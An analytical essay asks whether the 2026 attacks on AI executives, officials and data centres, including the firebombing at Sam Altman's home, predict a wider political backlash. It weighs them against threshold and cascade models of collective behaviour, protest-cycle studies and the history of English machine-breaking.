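# Do isolated attacks on a technology forecast a wider political backlash? Past cases and AI

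## The attacks on AI and the forecasting question

Most opposition to artificial intelligence (AI) is lawful, including protests, objections at council meetings and campaigns against sitting politicians. In 2025 and 2026, however, a few individuals and small groups attacked people and property connected with the technology, including executives of AI companies, local officials who had backed data centres (the large buildings full of computers on which AI systems run) and AI infrastructure. People have attacked new technologies before, sometimes amid broad political opposition and sometimes with no visible consequence. The attacks on AI therefore raise the question of how much, if at all, an isolated attack helps predict a wider political backlash. An isolated attack is violence or sabotage by one person or a small cell, with no open organisation directing it. A political backlash is opposition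 strong enough to change elections, laws, permits or official policy.

### Three incidents in April 2026

In Indianapolis, someone fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, a member of the City-County Council who was already in a political fight over data centres. In the same month, organisers with the Black Church Coalition warned that he and other councillors who appeared to defy their constituents on the subject could expect a fight come election season, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (2026). That warning was a promise to campaign against him, which opponents are entitled to make. Data centres seem the obvious motive for the shooting, but only evidence about the shooter can confirm it. The fact that the target was a politician is weak evidence of a political motive. When dozens of bullets hit a Georgia official's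 home in August 2026, Atlanta police arrested two people and said that politics had nothing to do with it, as 95.5 WSB reported in *Two arrested after dozens of bullets strike Georgia official’s home* (2026).

The second target was Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. On 10 April a man threw a firebomb at his San Francisco home. It landed on a metal gate and started a small fire, according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026), but injured nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards. Federal prosecutors allege that he had travelled to the city to kill Altman, and that at the headquarters he struck the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. They also say he was carrying a document titled "Your Last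 Warning". According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), its author argued against AI, called for the killing of AI chief executives and their investors, admitted trying to kill Altman and asked others to join his movement. Prosecutors say Moreno-Gama emailed a version to staff at his former college the same day.

Moreno-Gama faces separate federal and state prosecutions. The federal charges are attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries between five and 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. The state case alleges more serious intent, with two counts of attempted murder as well as arson and explosives offences, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas man charged with two counts of attempted murder* (2026). He pleaded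 not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, says that he was in a mental health crisis and that prosecutors have turned "a vandalism case into an attempted murder", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*.

Surveillance cameras recorded the incidents at the house and at the headquarters, so there is little doubt that they happened. At a bail hearing in May, Judge Kenneth Wine ruled that the evidence of a threat to public safety was strong enough to keep Moreno-Gama in jail, citing the violence against Altman and the length of the preparations. Wine also allowed that the defendant might be seriously mentally ill, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*. A bail ruling does not determine guilt. At another hearing on 8 July, the preliminary hearing,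 where a judge decides whether the evidence justifies a trial, was set for 19 August. The defence said then that its client had been acutely psychotic at the time of the attack. He had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion (treatment in place of prosecution), though his lawyers were not pursuing it for the moment, as ABC7 San Francisco reported in *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). No jury had heard any of the evidence by then, so what prosecutors say about his plans and motives is an allegation.

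The third incident is the least clear, and it may have had nothing to do with AI. Early on 12 April, two days after the firebomb, police answered reports of gunfire near Altman's home and arrested a woman of 25 and a man of 23. Officers seized three firearms and booked both for negligent discharge, an offence that doesn't require an intended victim. The Next Web (2026) described this as the second security incident at Altman's property in three days. The next morning, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News that the shooting was unrelated to Altman and that nothing indicated anyone had targeted his home.

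The number of attacks on AI in April therefore depends on who is counting and when. On 12 April, someone reading the headlines could have counted three in a month. Someone who accepts OpenAI's account of the gunfire would count two, and someone who requires a court's finding on motive would not count any yet. The most basic number a forecaster would want thus ranges from zero to three, and the quick count was the highest.

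### Which outcome is the forecast about?

Suppose someone had asked on 13 April whether that month's events made a mass backlash against AI more likely. People who ask this usually mean one of three things, and an attack bears on each differently.

One possible outcome is more attacks, which would take very few people. If five others had imitated the firebombing in the following months, 2026 would have looked like a year of anti-AI violence, yet five people are too few for an opinion poll to detect. The most direct evidence for this outcome is an attacker's attempt to recruit others, which is what prosecutors say Moreno-Gama's document was. This forecast matters to police and company security staff, but it is almost no help in predicting what the other 300-odd million people in the country will do.

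Another is a mass movement, meaning sustained, organised public action by many people over a shared demand. A movement needs organisers, money, places to meet and a demand that strangers can agree on. An attack provides none of these, though it might bring publicity, which could help or hurt. The Black Church Coalition, which warned the Indianapolis councillors, has some of what a movement needs on a small scale. It is a named group with members, a grievance it can state in a sentence, and a plan that ordinary people can join without risking prison.

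The political backlash takes a fairly concrete form in Indianapolis, where data centres have become an issue in campaigns against incumbent councillors and voters next elect the council in 2027. If several councillors lose their seats over data centres, that is a local backlash, whereas if they all keep their seats comfortably, the anger, though real, will not have changed who governs.

These outcomes often occur without each other. A movement can march for years and lose every vote. A council can refuse a permit because forty homeowners came to a meeting, without any movement or violence. Attacks can continue or even increase while a movement shrinks, and violence can hurt a cause by making its peaceful supporters look bad. So if a forecaster predicts a backlash among voters and officials after an attack, another attack doesn't confirm the prediction.

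A usable forecast also needs a threshold and a date, as in "At least three Indianapolis councillors who backed data centres will lose their seats in 2027." Without them, a forecast like "There will be a backlash against AI" can never be proved wrong, because the forecaster can always wait longer or count something smaller as a backlash.

### Indicators, reference classes and base rates

Forecasters call a sign a leading indicator if it changes before the thing they are forecasting, a coincident indicator if it changes at the same time, and a lagging indicator if it changes afterwards. For a restaurant owner trying to predict how busy Saturday will be, the bookings taken by Thursday are a leading indicator. The number of occupied tables on Saturday night is a coincident indicator. The accountant's figures at the end of the month are a lagging indicator, which can confirm that Saturday was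 good but comes too late to help the owner decide whether to hire another cook.

An attack can fall into any of these groups, depending on the outcome in question. In Indianapolis, the coalition could accuse councillors of defying their constituents only because many constituents already objected to data centres. The shots at Gibson's home were therefore at best a coincident indicator of local opposition, and perhaps a lagging one. They did come early relative to the 2027 council election, but so do many things that happen in a city in the eighteen months before a vote, and that alone doesn't make them leading indicators. The restaurant's bookings are useful because they rise before busy Saturdays and stay low before quiet ones. To use attacks the same way, we would need evidence that they tend to come before backlashes and are scarcer when no backlash follows, which the Indianapolis shooting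 alone cannot provide.

The natural place to look for such a pattern is the past. A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable to the present one, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that class. For example, someone who wants to know when a new kitchen will be finished can ignore the builder's promise and look at the last ten kitchens fitted on the same street. If seven ran over schedule, the base rate for a late kitchen is 70 per cent, and a sensible householder starts from that figure before considering anything special about this builder.

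The firebomb attack on Altman's home could be grouped with at least three kinds of past events. It could belong with attacks on new technologies, such as those by the machine-breakers of nineteenth-century England, with attacks on prominent business executives over many different grievances, or with attacks on famous people by strangers in a severe mental health crisis. Nobody would expect a political backlash to follow attacks of the last kind. All three descriptions may be true of this attack, and there is no reason to think that backlash has followed the three kinds of attack at similar rates.

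The lawyers in the Moreno-Gama case are also, in effect, arguing over how to classify the attack. When federal prosecutors announced their charges, United States Attorney Craig Missakian said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that it was meant to change public policy or coerce officials. Ward attributes the attack to illness. A court may eventually choose between these accounts, or accept some of each, but its verdict will be designed to settle one man's criminal liability, not to classify the attack for forecasters.

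The relevant base rate is the share of attacks, including forgotten ones, that were followed by a backlash. It is easier to start from famous backlashes and search backwards for violence, but that search nearly always finds some, because almost any large conflict has a violent fringe. Forgotten attacks are hard to collect because nothing came of them, so any list drawn from memory will make attacks look more predictive than they were.

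### Why "isolated" is a risky label

When officials or journalists call an attack isolated, they may mean that the attacker had no help, that few people share the grievance, or that nothing similar will follow. An attack can be isolated in one sense but not another, and people often wrongly treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

It can take a long time to establish whether an attacker had help. Two months after the firebombing, San Francisco police were still trying to identify a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel to request a late checkout for him, and were considering whether he had coordinated with someone, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026). The caller could have been an accomplice, or a friend who knew nothing of any plan. An accomplice would not change the classification under the definition given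 earlier, since two people would still be a small cell with no open organisation behind it. It would matter a good deal for the everyday sense of "isolated", in which a lone man acts on a private impulse.

The grievance looks much more widely shared than the willingness to attack. Prosecutors say that the document set out its author's views on the risks AI poses to humanity. Many people hold some version of that worry, and they express it by publishing papers, writing to legislators or joining peaceful protests. Ward told reporters that her client had himself been publicly advocating "peaceful measures" on the danger of AI, according to the Associated Press (2026). If she is right, he held a common opinion and then allegedly did something that almost nobody else who holds it has done. The people who share the opinion bear no blame for the firebomb. Their number matters to a forecaster, but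 the attack is a poor way to estimate it, because one attacker is compatible with a thousand worried people or with fifty million.

Mental illness complicates the forecasting question but does not settle it. Ward says that Moreno-Gama began seeing a psychiatrist in February and has more than one diagnosis. If a court accepts all of this, illness might explain why he, among everyone who fears AI, threw a firebomb, but it would not obviously explain why he targeted the head of an AI company. People in crisis draw on the fears around them, so even a delusional attack can be some evidence of what a society worries about. It is very weak evidence of how many people are worried or what they intend to do.

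The last meaning, that nothing similar will follow, is a forecast, although speakers usually present it as a description. Only later events can confirm it, because the first attack in a series and an attack that nobody repeats look the same on the day. Early judgments can be wrong in either direction. The gunfire of 12 April looked at first like the second attack in a series but, within about a day, after OpenAI's statement, it looked like an unrelated reckless act. An attack that officials dismiss as a one-off can turn out, a year later, to have had imitators.

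The people who describe the attacks also have interests of their own. A company may call them "isolated" to reassure staff and investors, or speak of a climate of hostility to put pressure on its critics. After the April attacks, Altman wrote a blog post calling for a de-escalation of anti-AI rhetoric, which links the violence to what other people had been saying. Peaceful campaigners have just as much reason to say that the attacker had nothing to do with them, and they may be right that there was no organisational link. These statements are weak evidence about whether a backlash is coming, because each speaker would probably have said the same thing either way.

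## Three views of what an attack tells a forecaster

AI companies and campaigners will describe an attack in whatever way suits them, but writers with less at stake also disagree about what attacks mean. Some see an early warning of a much wider revolt. Others see a chance event that carries no information about what the public will do. Still others see a late symptom of a conflict whose mass phase came first. The evidence for these views comes from a theory of why revolutions surprise people, the arithmetic of rare events, and counts of protests in Italy and West Germany during the Cold War.

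### An early warning

*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) asks why revolutions that look inevitable afterwards surprise almost everybody beforehand, including the revolutionaries. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. In May 1978 the Shah's wife was asking who Khomeini was. Khomeini, the exiled cleric who would replace the Shah, said publicly that the regime was about to collapse, but that spring he told close associates that the Shah would probably survive. Kuran compares these misjudgements with similar ones from France before 1789 and Russia before February 1917.

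His answer is that people hide what they think. Someone who hates a government but believes that few others do will keep quiet, or even cheer, because open opposition is costly. Kuran calls this preference falsification. In his model each person has a private preference x, between 0 (wholly for the government) and 1 (wholly for the opposition), and must publicly back one side. Let S be the share of the public that the person expects to side openly with the opposition. The payoffs are then:

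- for backing the government, f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)
- for backing the opposition, F(S) + N(x)

The terms f and F stand for the social rewards of belonging to a camp, which grow with the camp's size. N stands for the comfort of saying what one believes, which grows as a person's public position gets closer to their private one. While S is near zero, the rewards of belonging to the government's large camp outweigh the discomfort of lying for nearly everyone, and the regime looks secure. Even a trivial event can raise S enough that the people nearest the dividing line switch sides. Their switching raises S again, which brings over the next group.

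In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter had already shown how sensitive such a process can be. He defined a person's threshold as the number or share of other people who must act before that person will. He imagined 100 people milling around in a square, one with each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join in. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and the process continues until all 100 are rioting.

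If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the average threshold rises from 49.5 to 49.51. The instigator still breaks the window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two people to act, so the riot ends with one rioter. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would blame the full riot on a crowd of radicals and the broken window on "a demented troublemaker", though the two crowds are almost identical.

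In his general rule, F(r) now stands for the share of the crowd whose thresholds are at or below r, and r(t) is the share rioting at time t. Then r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], and the share rioting settles where F(r) = r. Evenly spaced thresholds are a special case, so he also tried a bell curve with an average of 25. With a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around an average) of 12, the riot stalls at about four people out of 100. With a standard deviation of 13, a difference no opinion poll could reliably detect, nearly everyone joins.

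Together these models make the best argument for the early-warning view. A firebombing can be the act of one disturbed person and still take place in a society that is a small push from revolt, without anyone knowing it. Office workers who dislike the AI tools their employers have bought may praise them in meetings because everyone else seems to. A shocking event, and the reaction to it, could show them how many others feel the same. Jasmine Sun, in *AI populism's warning shots*, places the attacks at the far end of a broad anger at elites that is now turning on AI billionaires, especially among young people who hear that AI is the reason they cannot find work. (She notes the youth of two suspects, aged 23 and 25. Those are the ages of the pair whom police arrested over the gunfire of 12 April, which OpenAI said had nothing to do with Altman.)

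The threshold model also weakens the forecast. Both of Granovetter's crowds contain the instigator, so the window breaks in both, and a forecaster who sees only the broken window cannot tell which crowd it is. The useful sign is whether a second person joins. A second act can even change the outcome. If a passing drunk smashed another window in front of the stalled crowd, two people would have acted, both people with threshold 2 would join them, and everyone else would follow. Early-warning writers therefore have good reason to worry about imitators, but little reason to read much into a first attack.

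What people are joining also matters. Granovetter's rioters join partly because a bigger crowd makes each person less likely to be arrested, but a second firebomber in another city on another night gets no such protection. Hardly any of the people angry about AI are considering a firebomb. They are deciding whether to sign a petition, go to a hearing or change their vote, and they look to see whether other petitioners and voters are doing the same. An attack brings them closer to acting only if they count the attacker as someone who has already joined their side, and many would be insulted by that suggestion.

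Discontent with AI may not be hidden. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, objected that cascade models rely on the scarcity of information in authoritarian states, and that identical triggers can fizzle or spread. Americans have had no comparable reason to hide their dislike of AI from pollsters. In March 2026 an NBC poll put AI's net favourability among people aged 18 to 34 at minus 44. A defender of the early-warning view can reply that such polls reveal the dislike but not its salience, which is how much the issue matters to people when they vote or act. Someone may know that the neighbours dislike AI without knowing that they would vote out a councillor over it. This is a fair reply, but a forecaster can ask people about salience directly, without waiting for an attack.

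Kuran's three examples are also all revolutions that happened. He chose them because they surprised people, which suited his question, but this leaves out every unpopular government that survived incidents that could have set off a revolution. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019), which tests his theory with computer simulations, starts from the observation that such cascades are possible but rare.

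Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer in international relations at the University of Bath, argues that attacks can be an early warning even if most people don't secretly support the attackers. Lubrano (2026), in *War Against Technology*, reviews several months of attacks in Europe and North America, including arson at a data-centre building site outside Paris, sabotage that blacked out 45,000 homes in Berlin, and the two April attacks in Indianapolis and San Francisco. He thinks it would be misleading to call them a coordinated campaign, but also misleading to call them isolated, because scattered people with different beliefs are converging on similar targets.

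Lubrano's explanation of why they converge starts with a belief common among anti-technology extremists, that technology is a single system, a "mega-machine" in which people are cogs. This system can seem to threaten people's material security, through lost jobs and widening inequality, their ontological security, meaning their sense of who they are and that their lives are their own, and their existence, or nature's. AI raises all three fears, which makes it a symbol for people who share little else. Attackers target individuals, such as chief executives and researchers, because a famous victim draws attention to the cause, and infrastructure because they hope the system will fail without it.

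Several attackers who independently choose the same target are better evidence of a common cause than a single attacker. But that cause may only be the news. Altman is the best-known person in AI, so someone looking for a person to blame would probably pick him whether or not many others shared the grievance. In *A Silent Escalation* (2026), Lubrano calls the attacks indicators of "a broader rise in extremism", but stresses that most people with worries about AI do not advocate violence. He forecasts continued sabotage and perhaps more copycats, rather than a mass revolt. Even the rise in extremism is hard to measure because, as he notes, nobody has built a comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks.

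Other people blur these outcomes. Jacobin's *The Anti-Tech Backlash Is Going to Grow Stronger* (2025), which reviewed Lubrano's book before the April attacks, has a caption predicting that anti-technology extremism will grow. A reader could easily mistake the headline and the caption for a single forecast.

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, writing for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center in April 2026, asked why people direct their anger at something as diffuse as AI towards particular people and buildings. According to Small Wars Journal's *Artificial Intelligence and the Structural Drivers of Political Violence* (2026), he complains that terrorism researchers have studied how violent groups might use AI but missed what AI does to the society around them. His answer centres on what he calls the accountability gap. For example, an algorithm refuses someone's benefits claim. The people who designed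 it months earlier knew nothing about the claimant, and no official made the decision. The claimant has been harmed but has nobody to blame, and so turns on a visible target, such as a chief executive, a councillor who approved a data centre, or the data centre itself.

He adds that legislatures, courts, regulators and retraining schemes take years or decades to adapt, while AI spreads in months. Some people conclude that these lawful channels are closed to them, and a few of those may turn to violence. He does not claim to predict how often violence will occur or when. He acknowledges that hundreds of millions of people have the grievances he describes, while fewer than a handful of alleged attackers have acted on them. He answers that grievance is necessary for such violence but not sufficient.

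That is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it gives the forecaster little help. If grievance is necessary for an attack, an attack confirms that the grievance exists, which the polls had already established. The point about closed channels may even count against the early-warning view, because a political backlash works through elections, laws and permits, and so needs those channels to be open. Russell Lundberg, a professor of security studies, gives an example in HSToday's *Violence Against AI Has Started, and It is Following a Familiar Pattern*. New York's taxi and ride-hail drivers, facing competition from robotaxis, changed policy without attacking anything. They pressed their case through a union of 28,000 members, and the state withdrew its plan for the vehicles and the city let a testing permit expire. If attacks come mainly from people who cannot do what those drivers did, they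 may be most common where a backlash is least able to form. Attacks and a backlash could still occur in the same country, since a union member in New York and an unemployed graduate elsewhere face very different obstacles.

### Noise

Whoever shot at Ron Gibson's house in Indianapolis left a note reading "No Data Centers". The note makes the motive clearer than the choice of target alone would, but it doesn't show that the shooter represented anyone else. Abrams (2026), in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, points out that many of Gibson's constituents objected loudly to the data centre he had backed, and only one of them turned to violence. The shooting is therefore better evidence about the attacker than about the neighbours.

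Even the attacker's grievance may stay unclear. As HSToday notes, the words on Gibson's doorstep could come from someone furious about a utility bill, whose anger would end if the project did, or from someone with a wider conviction who would stay angry whatever happened to any one building.

Small numbers also vary by chance. If a country has enough angry and unstable people to produce an average of one attack a year, and the attacks are independent of one another, it will have no attacks in about 37 per cent of years and two or more in about 26 per cent. A commentator who sees none one year and two the next might conclude that anger is surging, even though nothing about the public has changed.

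The Indianapolis shooting and the firebombing came four days apart in April 2026, which looks harder to explain by chance, but how unlikely that is depends on which attacks are counted. If independent attacks on AI in the United States average one a year, a pair that close together would turn up in roughly one year in ninety. Lubrano's list covers two continents and all kinds of technology. If attacks across that wider territory average one a month, chance alone would produce such a pair more than once a year. Without a database nobody knows which average is right, so we can't conclude much from the timing.

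Attackers also tend to get caught. Theodore Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1996 in a solo campaign against technology. Though few attackers have been more famous, no mass movement formed behind him, and computers came into everyday use while he was still mailing bombs. Individualists Tending Towards the Wild, a network that killed a nanotechnology scientist in Mexico in 2011, claimed 48 attacks before its activity declined, according to Lubrano, and no popular revolt against nanotechnology followed. Police can stop one person or a small cell far more easily than a movement, so a campaign of attacks often ends before it can grow into one. People later forget these campaigns and remember the attacks that happened to come before a movement.

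Katherine Dee, writing in The Spectator in April 2026, predicted that attacks over AI would get worse but fail, because the attackers fixate on the technology itself. She thinks a better-organised movement aimed at owners might still do better than the Luddites, the English machine-breakers. If she is right, the attacks are separate from the movement, and a forecaster interested in the movement should watch for organisers.

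Complacent people have dismissed real revolts as noise before, but in Kuran's cases they were ignoring crowds. Two days before the Russian monarchy fell in 1917, during a general strike, the Tsarina described events in the capital as "a hooligan movement" that would pass. In June 1978, as street demonstrations grew rapidly, the Shah still thought that the demonstrators came from the fanatic fringe of Iranian society. These cases give good reason to take it seriously when large numbers of ordinary people begin to act in the open, but they do not show that a lone attacker deserves the same attention.

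A better objection is that the arithmetic above treats attacks as independent, and they are not. Months before the firebombing, Moreno-Gama reportedly talked in a podcast interview about "Luigi'ing" chief executives, a reference to Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. The document prosecutors attribute to Moreno-Gama mentions setting an example for others. If one attack makes the next more likely, attacks will cluster, and the first will help predict later ones. But it is informative about the small number of people who might copy an attacker, which is useful to a company's security staff and much less useful for forecasting an election.

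An attack may also matter because of how the authorities respond. Lubrano warns that treating peaceful critics as security threats would feed the grievances that extremists exploit. A government that answered a firebombing by harassing residents' groups could cause a backlash that the firebombing alone would not have. Suppression can keep attacks from mattering, as the noise view expects, only if the state targets attackers and leaves lawful opponents alone.

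### A late symptom

Protest often comes in waves, called protest cycles, that rise, peak and decline across a society. During a cycle, new groups pick up demands and tactics from those who started it. Sociologists' studies of these cycles suggest that organised attacks by small groups occur mostly in the later stages.

In *Unwanted Children* (1986), Donatella della Porta and Sidney Tarrow examined protest in Italy between 1966 and 1973, a period of student revolt and huge strikes. They used a record of protest events drawn from a daily newspaper, the *Corriere della Sera*, to compare how often violent and peaceful protest occurred over time. There was some violence from the start, but early on it was small in scale, mostly unplanned, and grew out of mass actions, as when an occupation or a march turned into a clash with police or political opponents. Peaceful protest spread faster than violent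 protest while the wave was rising. As the crowds thinned, violence made up a larger share of the remaining protest, and small groups that had come to specialise in violence committed more of it.

Their explanation is competition for activists. A growing movement attracts plenty of newcomers without violence. When interest declines, organisations compete for fewer activists. Some begin to cooperate with parties and unions and take part in ordinary politics, while others try to stand out by becoming more extreme. The extremism drives more moderates away, which shrinks the movement further and leaves the violent groups more isolated. In this sense, the small clandestine groups were an unwanted product of the mass movement.

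In *The Dynamics of Protest Waves*, Ruud Koopmans (1993) found a broadly similar sequence in West Germany between 1965 and 1989, also using counts of protest events from news reports but over a much longer period. In his account, a wave tends to open with disruptive but nonviolent actions, such as sit-ins. Larger and more moderate demonstrations follow, often backed by professional organisations. Towards the end, most activists move into conventional politics and a minority turns violent.

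Koopmans linked the stages to three ways protesters can have an impact. They can do something new, turn out in large numbers, or be militant. Novelty wears off as the authorities learn to handle each tactic and reporters lose interest. Organisers then seek numbers by holding moderate events that anyone can attend. When turnout also declines, some of the remaining protesters turn to militancy.

If this pattern holds for AI, an attack would be a poor sign of a coming backlash, because most people who were going to mobilise would already have done so. At best it would confirm a mobilisation that a forecaster could have seen more easily in attendance at meetings and marches.

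Both studies rely on newspapers, which report violence more readily than peaceful protest. A constant bias would exaggerate the amount of violence throughout the cycle and leave the trend roughly right. But the bias may grow as a cause goes out of fashion, because editors lose interest in peaceful marches sooner than in bombings. Violence would then seem to take up a larger share at the end of a wave partly because newspapers were reporting fewer of the peaceful marches. The bias probably cannot account for the whole pattern, since clandestine organisations did form in both countries, but it makes the exact proportions doubtful.

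Another, more serious limit for forecasting is that Della Porta and Tarrow started from a large wave of protest and asked when violence occurred within it, while a forecaster starts from an act of violence and asks whether a wave surrounds it, precedes it or follows it. Studies of large waves cannot answer that, because they leave out attacks that happened without a wave. A single attack also does not show what stage a wave has reached, since violence occurred at every stage of the Italian one. The kind of violence is some help, because clashes at the edge of mass demonstrations were typical of the rise and planned attacks by small groups of the decline. By that test, the firebombing looks like an attack from a wave's decline. But Italy had seen factory occupations and strikes by millions of workers before planned attacks by small groups became typical, and nothing on that scale had happened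 over AI by April 2026.

Defenders of the late-symptom view can argue that the relevant cycle is older than AI. Some of the European cells on Lubrano's list belong to an anarchist scene with a long history, and the Vulkangruppe, the network that claimed the Berlin sabotage, has been active since 2011. Such attacks might be leftovers of earlier movements that have found a new target. Defenders can also argue that the cycle is local. In Indianapolis the lawful opposition came before the shooting, and what happens to one city council may depend more on that opposition than on anything national. The second answer is more convincing, but a local cycle can still be growing when someone turns violent, as the campaign against incumbent councillors in Indianapolis was.

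### Where the disagreement lies

If attacks are an early warning, they should become more frequent before lawful opposition grows. If they are a late symptom, planned attacks should increase after the largest protests are over. If they are noise, there should be no regular order. These predictions are hard to test because much depends on which lawful activity a person chooses to date. The Lowy Institute points out that the Luddites first sought negotiation and regulation, and that some turned to violence only after repeated failure. Lundberg, in HSToday, puts disorganised local violence first, followed decades later by the organised movements that carried the grievance into revolutionary politics. Both can be right about the same people, because a failed petition can precede a riot and a union can follow it.

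An attack can also precede a backlash by coincidence. Arsonists attacked Tesla in Frankfurt in 2023, and the Vulkangruppe stopped production at its factory outside Berlin in 2024. In 2025 large, lawful protests against the company spread under the name Tesla Takedown. The order of events fits the theory that sabotage is an early warning, but a forecaster also needs some reason to expect protests to follow sabotage, and the two groups had different complaints. According to Lubrano, the protesters objected to Elon Musk's role in the US government, whereas the saboteurs saw Tesla as a symbol of surveillance and of environmental damage passed off as green innovation.

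The views disagree more sharply about how violence affects public support, since the early-warning view holds only if an attack emboldens people, or at least doesn't scare them off. After the firebombing, according to Lubrano, some people online suggested that "this should be a nightly occurrence". But posting a comment takes little effort, and nobody knows how many of those people would go to a council meeting. An attack could also have the opposite effect. In Kuran's terms, if it makes critics of AI look dangerous, openly joining them becomes riskier, F(S) falls, and some people who had been about to speak up will stay quiet. Their private opinions would not change, so an attack could increase hidden discontent while reducing visible discontent. On the late-symptom view, this loss of moderates is part of how a movement dies. Experiments on how people react to violent protest are directly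 relevant to this question.

Lundberg thinks AI resembles earlier cases closely enough for their history to help, and that people who find the comparison with the Industrial Revolution soothing have forgotten how violent that period was. Will Rinehart is also alarmed but does not accept the analogy. His op-ed *A violent reaction to AI is bubbling* (2026), whose headline adds that this is not the Luddites' era, describes a dark form of anti-technology politics taking shape. He cites the April attacks and crowds attacking autonomous taxis as evidence, and accuses some people of trying to "terrorize the people and institutions embracing" the future. His alarm is consistent with his rejection of the analogy, since an attack can be serious even if the past is a bad guide to what comes after it.

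There are some good reasons to think AI differs from earlier technologies. Veilleux-Lepage stresses how fast it has spread. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within months, while electricity took decades to reach American homes, which gave laws and unions far more time to catch up. AI also threatens a wider range of workers than the stocking-makers and farm labourers of earlier cases, including graduates in law, finance and software, who have almost no unions. And some opponents fear that AI could cause human extinction, a grievance that no wage agreement could settle.

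One difference from the Luddites' time, the wider right to vote, points towards a stronger backlash and perhaps fewer attacks. Most English workers then had no vote, so they could not remove a member of Parliament however angry they were. Indianapolis voters can remove their councillors in 2027, whether or not there is another shooting.

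## Machine-breaking in England, 1811 to 1832

At most three per cent of the English population could vote in the early nineteenth century. Workers who lost their livelihood to a machine could still petition, bargain with their employers or break the machine. The Luddites attacked textile machinery in the Midlands and the North, mainly in 1811 and 1812, and Parliament responded by making frame-breaking a capital crime. Farm labourers destroyed threshing machines across the South and East in the Swing riots, which began in 1830. Less than two years after those riots began, Parliament passed the Great Reform Act of 1832, the first major change to the electoral rules in nearly 200 years. The two cases therefore offer conflicting evidence on whether attacks on machines foretell political change.

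### The Luddites

The textile workers of the Luddite counties had tried lawful methods first. In the 1770s the framework knitters of the East Midlands, who made stockings on hand-operated frames, petitioned Parliament to regulate their pay. When the Commons rejected their bill in 1779, knitters in Nottingham rioted and broke frames. The croppers of Yorkshire, skilled men who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy shears, spent years asking Parliament to enforce old laws against a finishing machine called the gig mill. Parliament suspended those laws from 1803 and repealed them in 1809. Cotton weavers asked for a minimum wage in 1808, and MPs refused. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 had made it a crime for workers to band together over pay, though many did so quietly.

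By 1811 the war with Napoleon had closed export markets and food was expensive. Nottinghamshire employers were cutting rates and using wide frames to make cheap stockings that soon fell apart. The stocking frame was more than 200 years old, and the knitters mostly objected to how employers used it. On 11 March, after soldiers broke up a protest in Nottingham, men went to the nearby village of Arnold and smashed about sixty frames. The attacks resumed in November, and by the following February knitters had broken roughly a thousand frames. Threatening letters carried the name of Ned Ludd, an invented leader. In Yorkshire croppers attacked the new shearing frames, and in Lancashire and Cheshire crowds attacked power looms.

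In March 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent about 12,000 troops to the disturbed counties. In April more than a hundred men attacked a mill at Rawfolds in Yorkshire, and its defenders shot two of the attackers dead. Later that month Luddites murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall. The authorities at York hanged 17 men the following January. Smaller outbreaks followed in 1814 and 1816.

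The knitters kept lobbying while the frame-breaking went on. In 1812 their committee, led by Gravener Henson, got a weakened bill to regulate the trade through the Commons, but the House of Lords rejected it in July. In 1813 and 1814 Parliament repealed the old laws that had let magistrates fix wages and had required apprenticeships. No political backlash against the machines followed, since the legal changes of those years went against the workers.

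In this case, failed petitions predicted attacks better than attacks predicted changes in policy, though many petitioners accepted a refusal quietly. The attacks' longer-term effect is less clear. After 1815, a mass campaign for parliamentary reform grew in some of the same northern districts, and in 1819 cavalry charged a huge reform meeting in Manchester, in what became known as the Peterloo massacre. The historian E. P. Thompson saw the Luddites as part of a continuous underground tradition that fed this campaign, while other historians have treated them as parties to an industrial dispute. The postwar slump and the return of large numbers of soldiers looking for work could have produced a reform campaign without the Luddites.

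### Threshing machines and Captain Swing

Threshing separates grain from husks and straw. Before the machines, labourers did it in barns through the winter, beating the crop with a swinging stick called a flail. The work provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, and farmers bought the machines faster after 1810 as they became cheaper and more reliable. With a horse-driven machine, one worker could do the work of about five.

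In August 1830 labourers in Kent began burning barns and hayricks, breaking threshing machines, demanding money and higher wages, and sending threatening letters signed by "Captain Swing", a made-up avenger. The unrest stayed mostly in Kent until October, spread through the grain-growing counties of the South and East in November, and had largely ended by February. Historians have catalogued nearly 3,000 incidents, including attacks on 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. Labourers had other grievances besides the machines. The 1829 harvest had failed, and landowners had enclosed common land where labourers once kept a cow or a few sheep.

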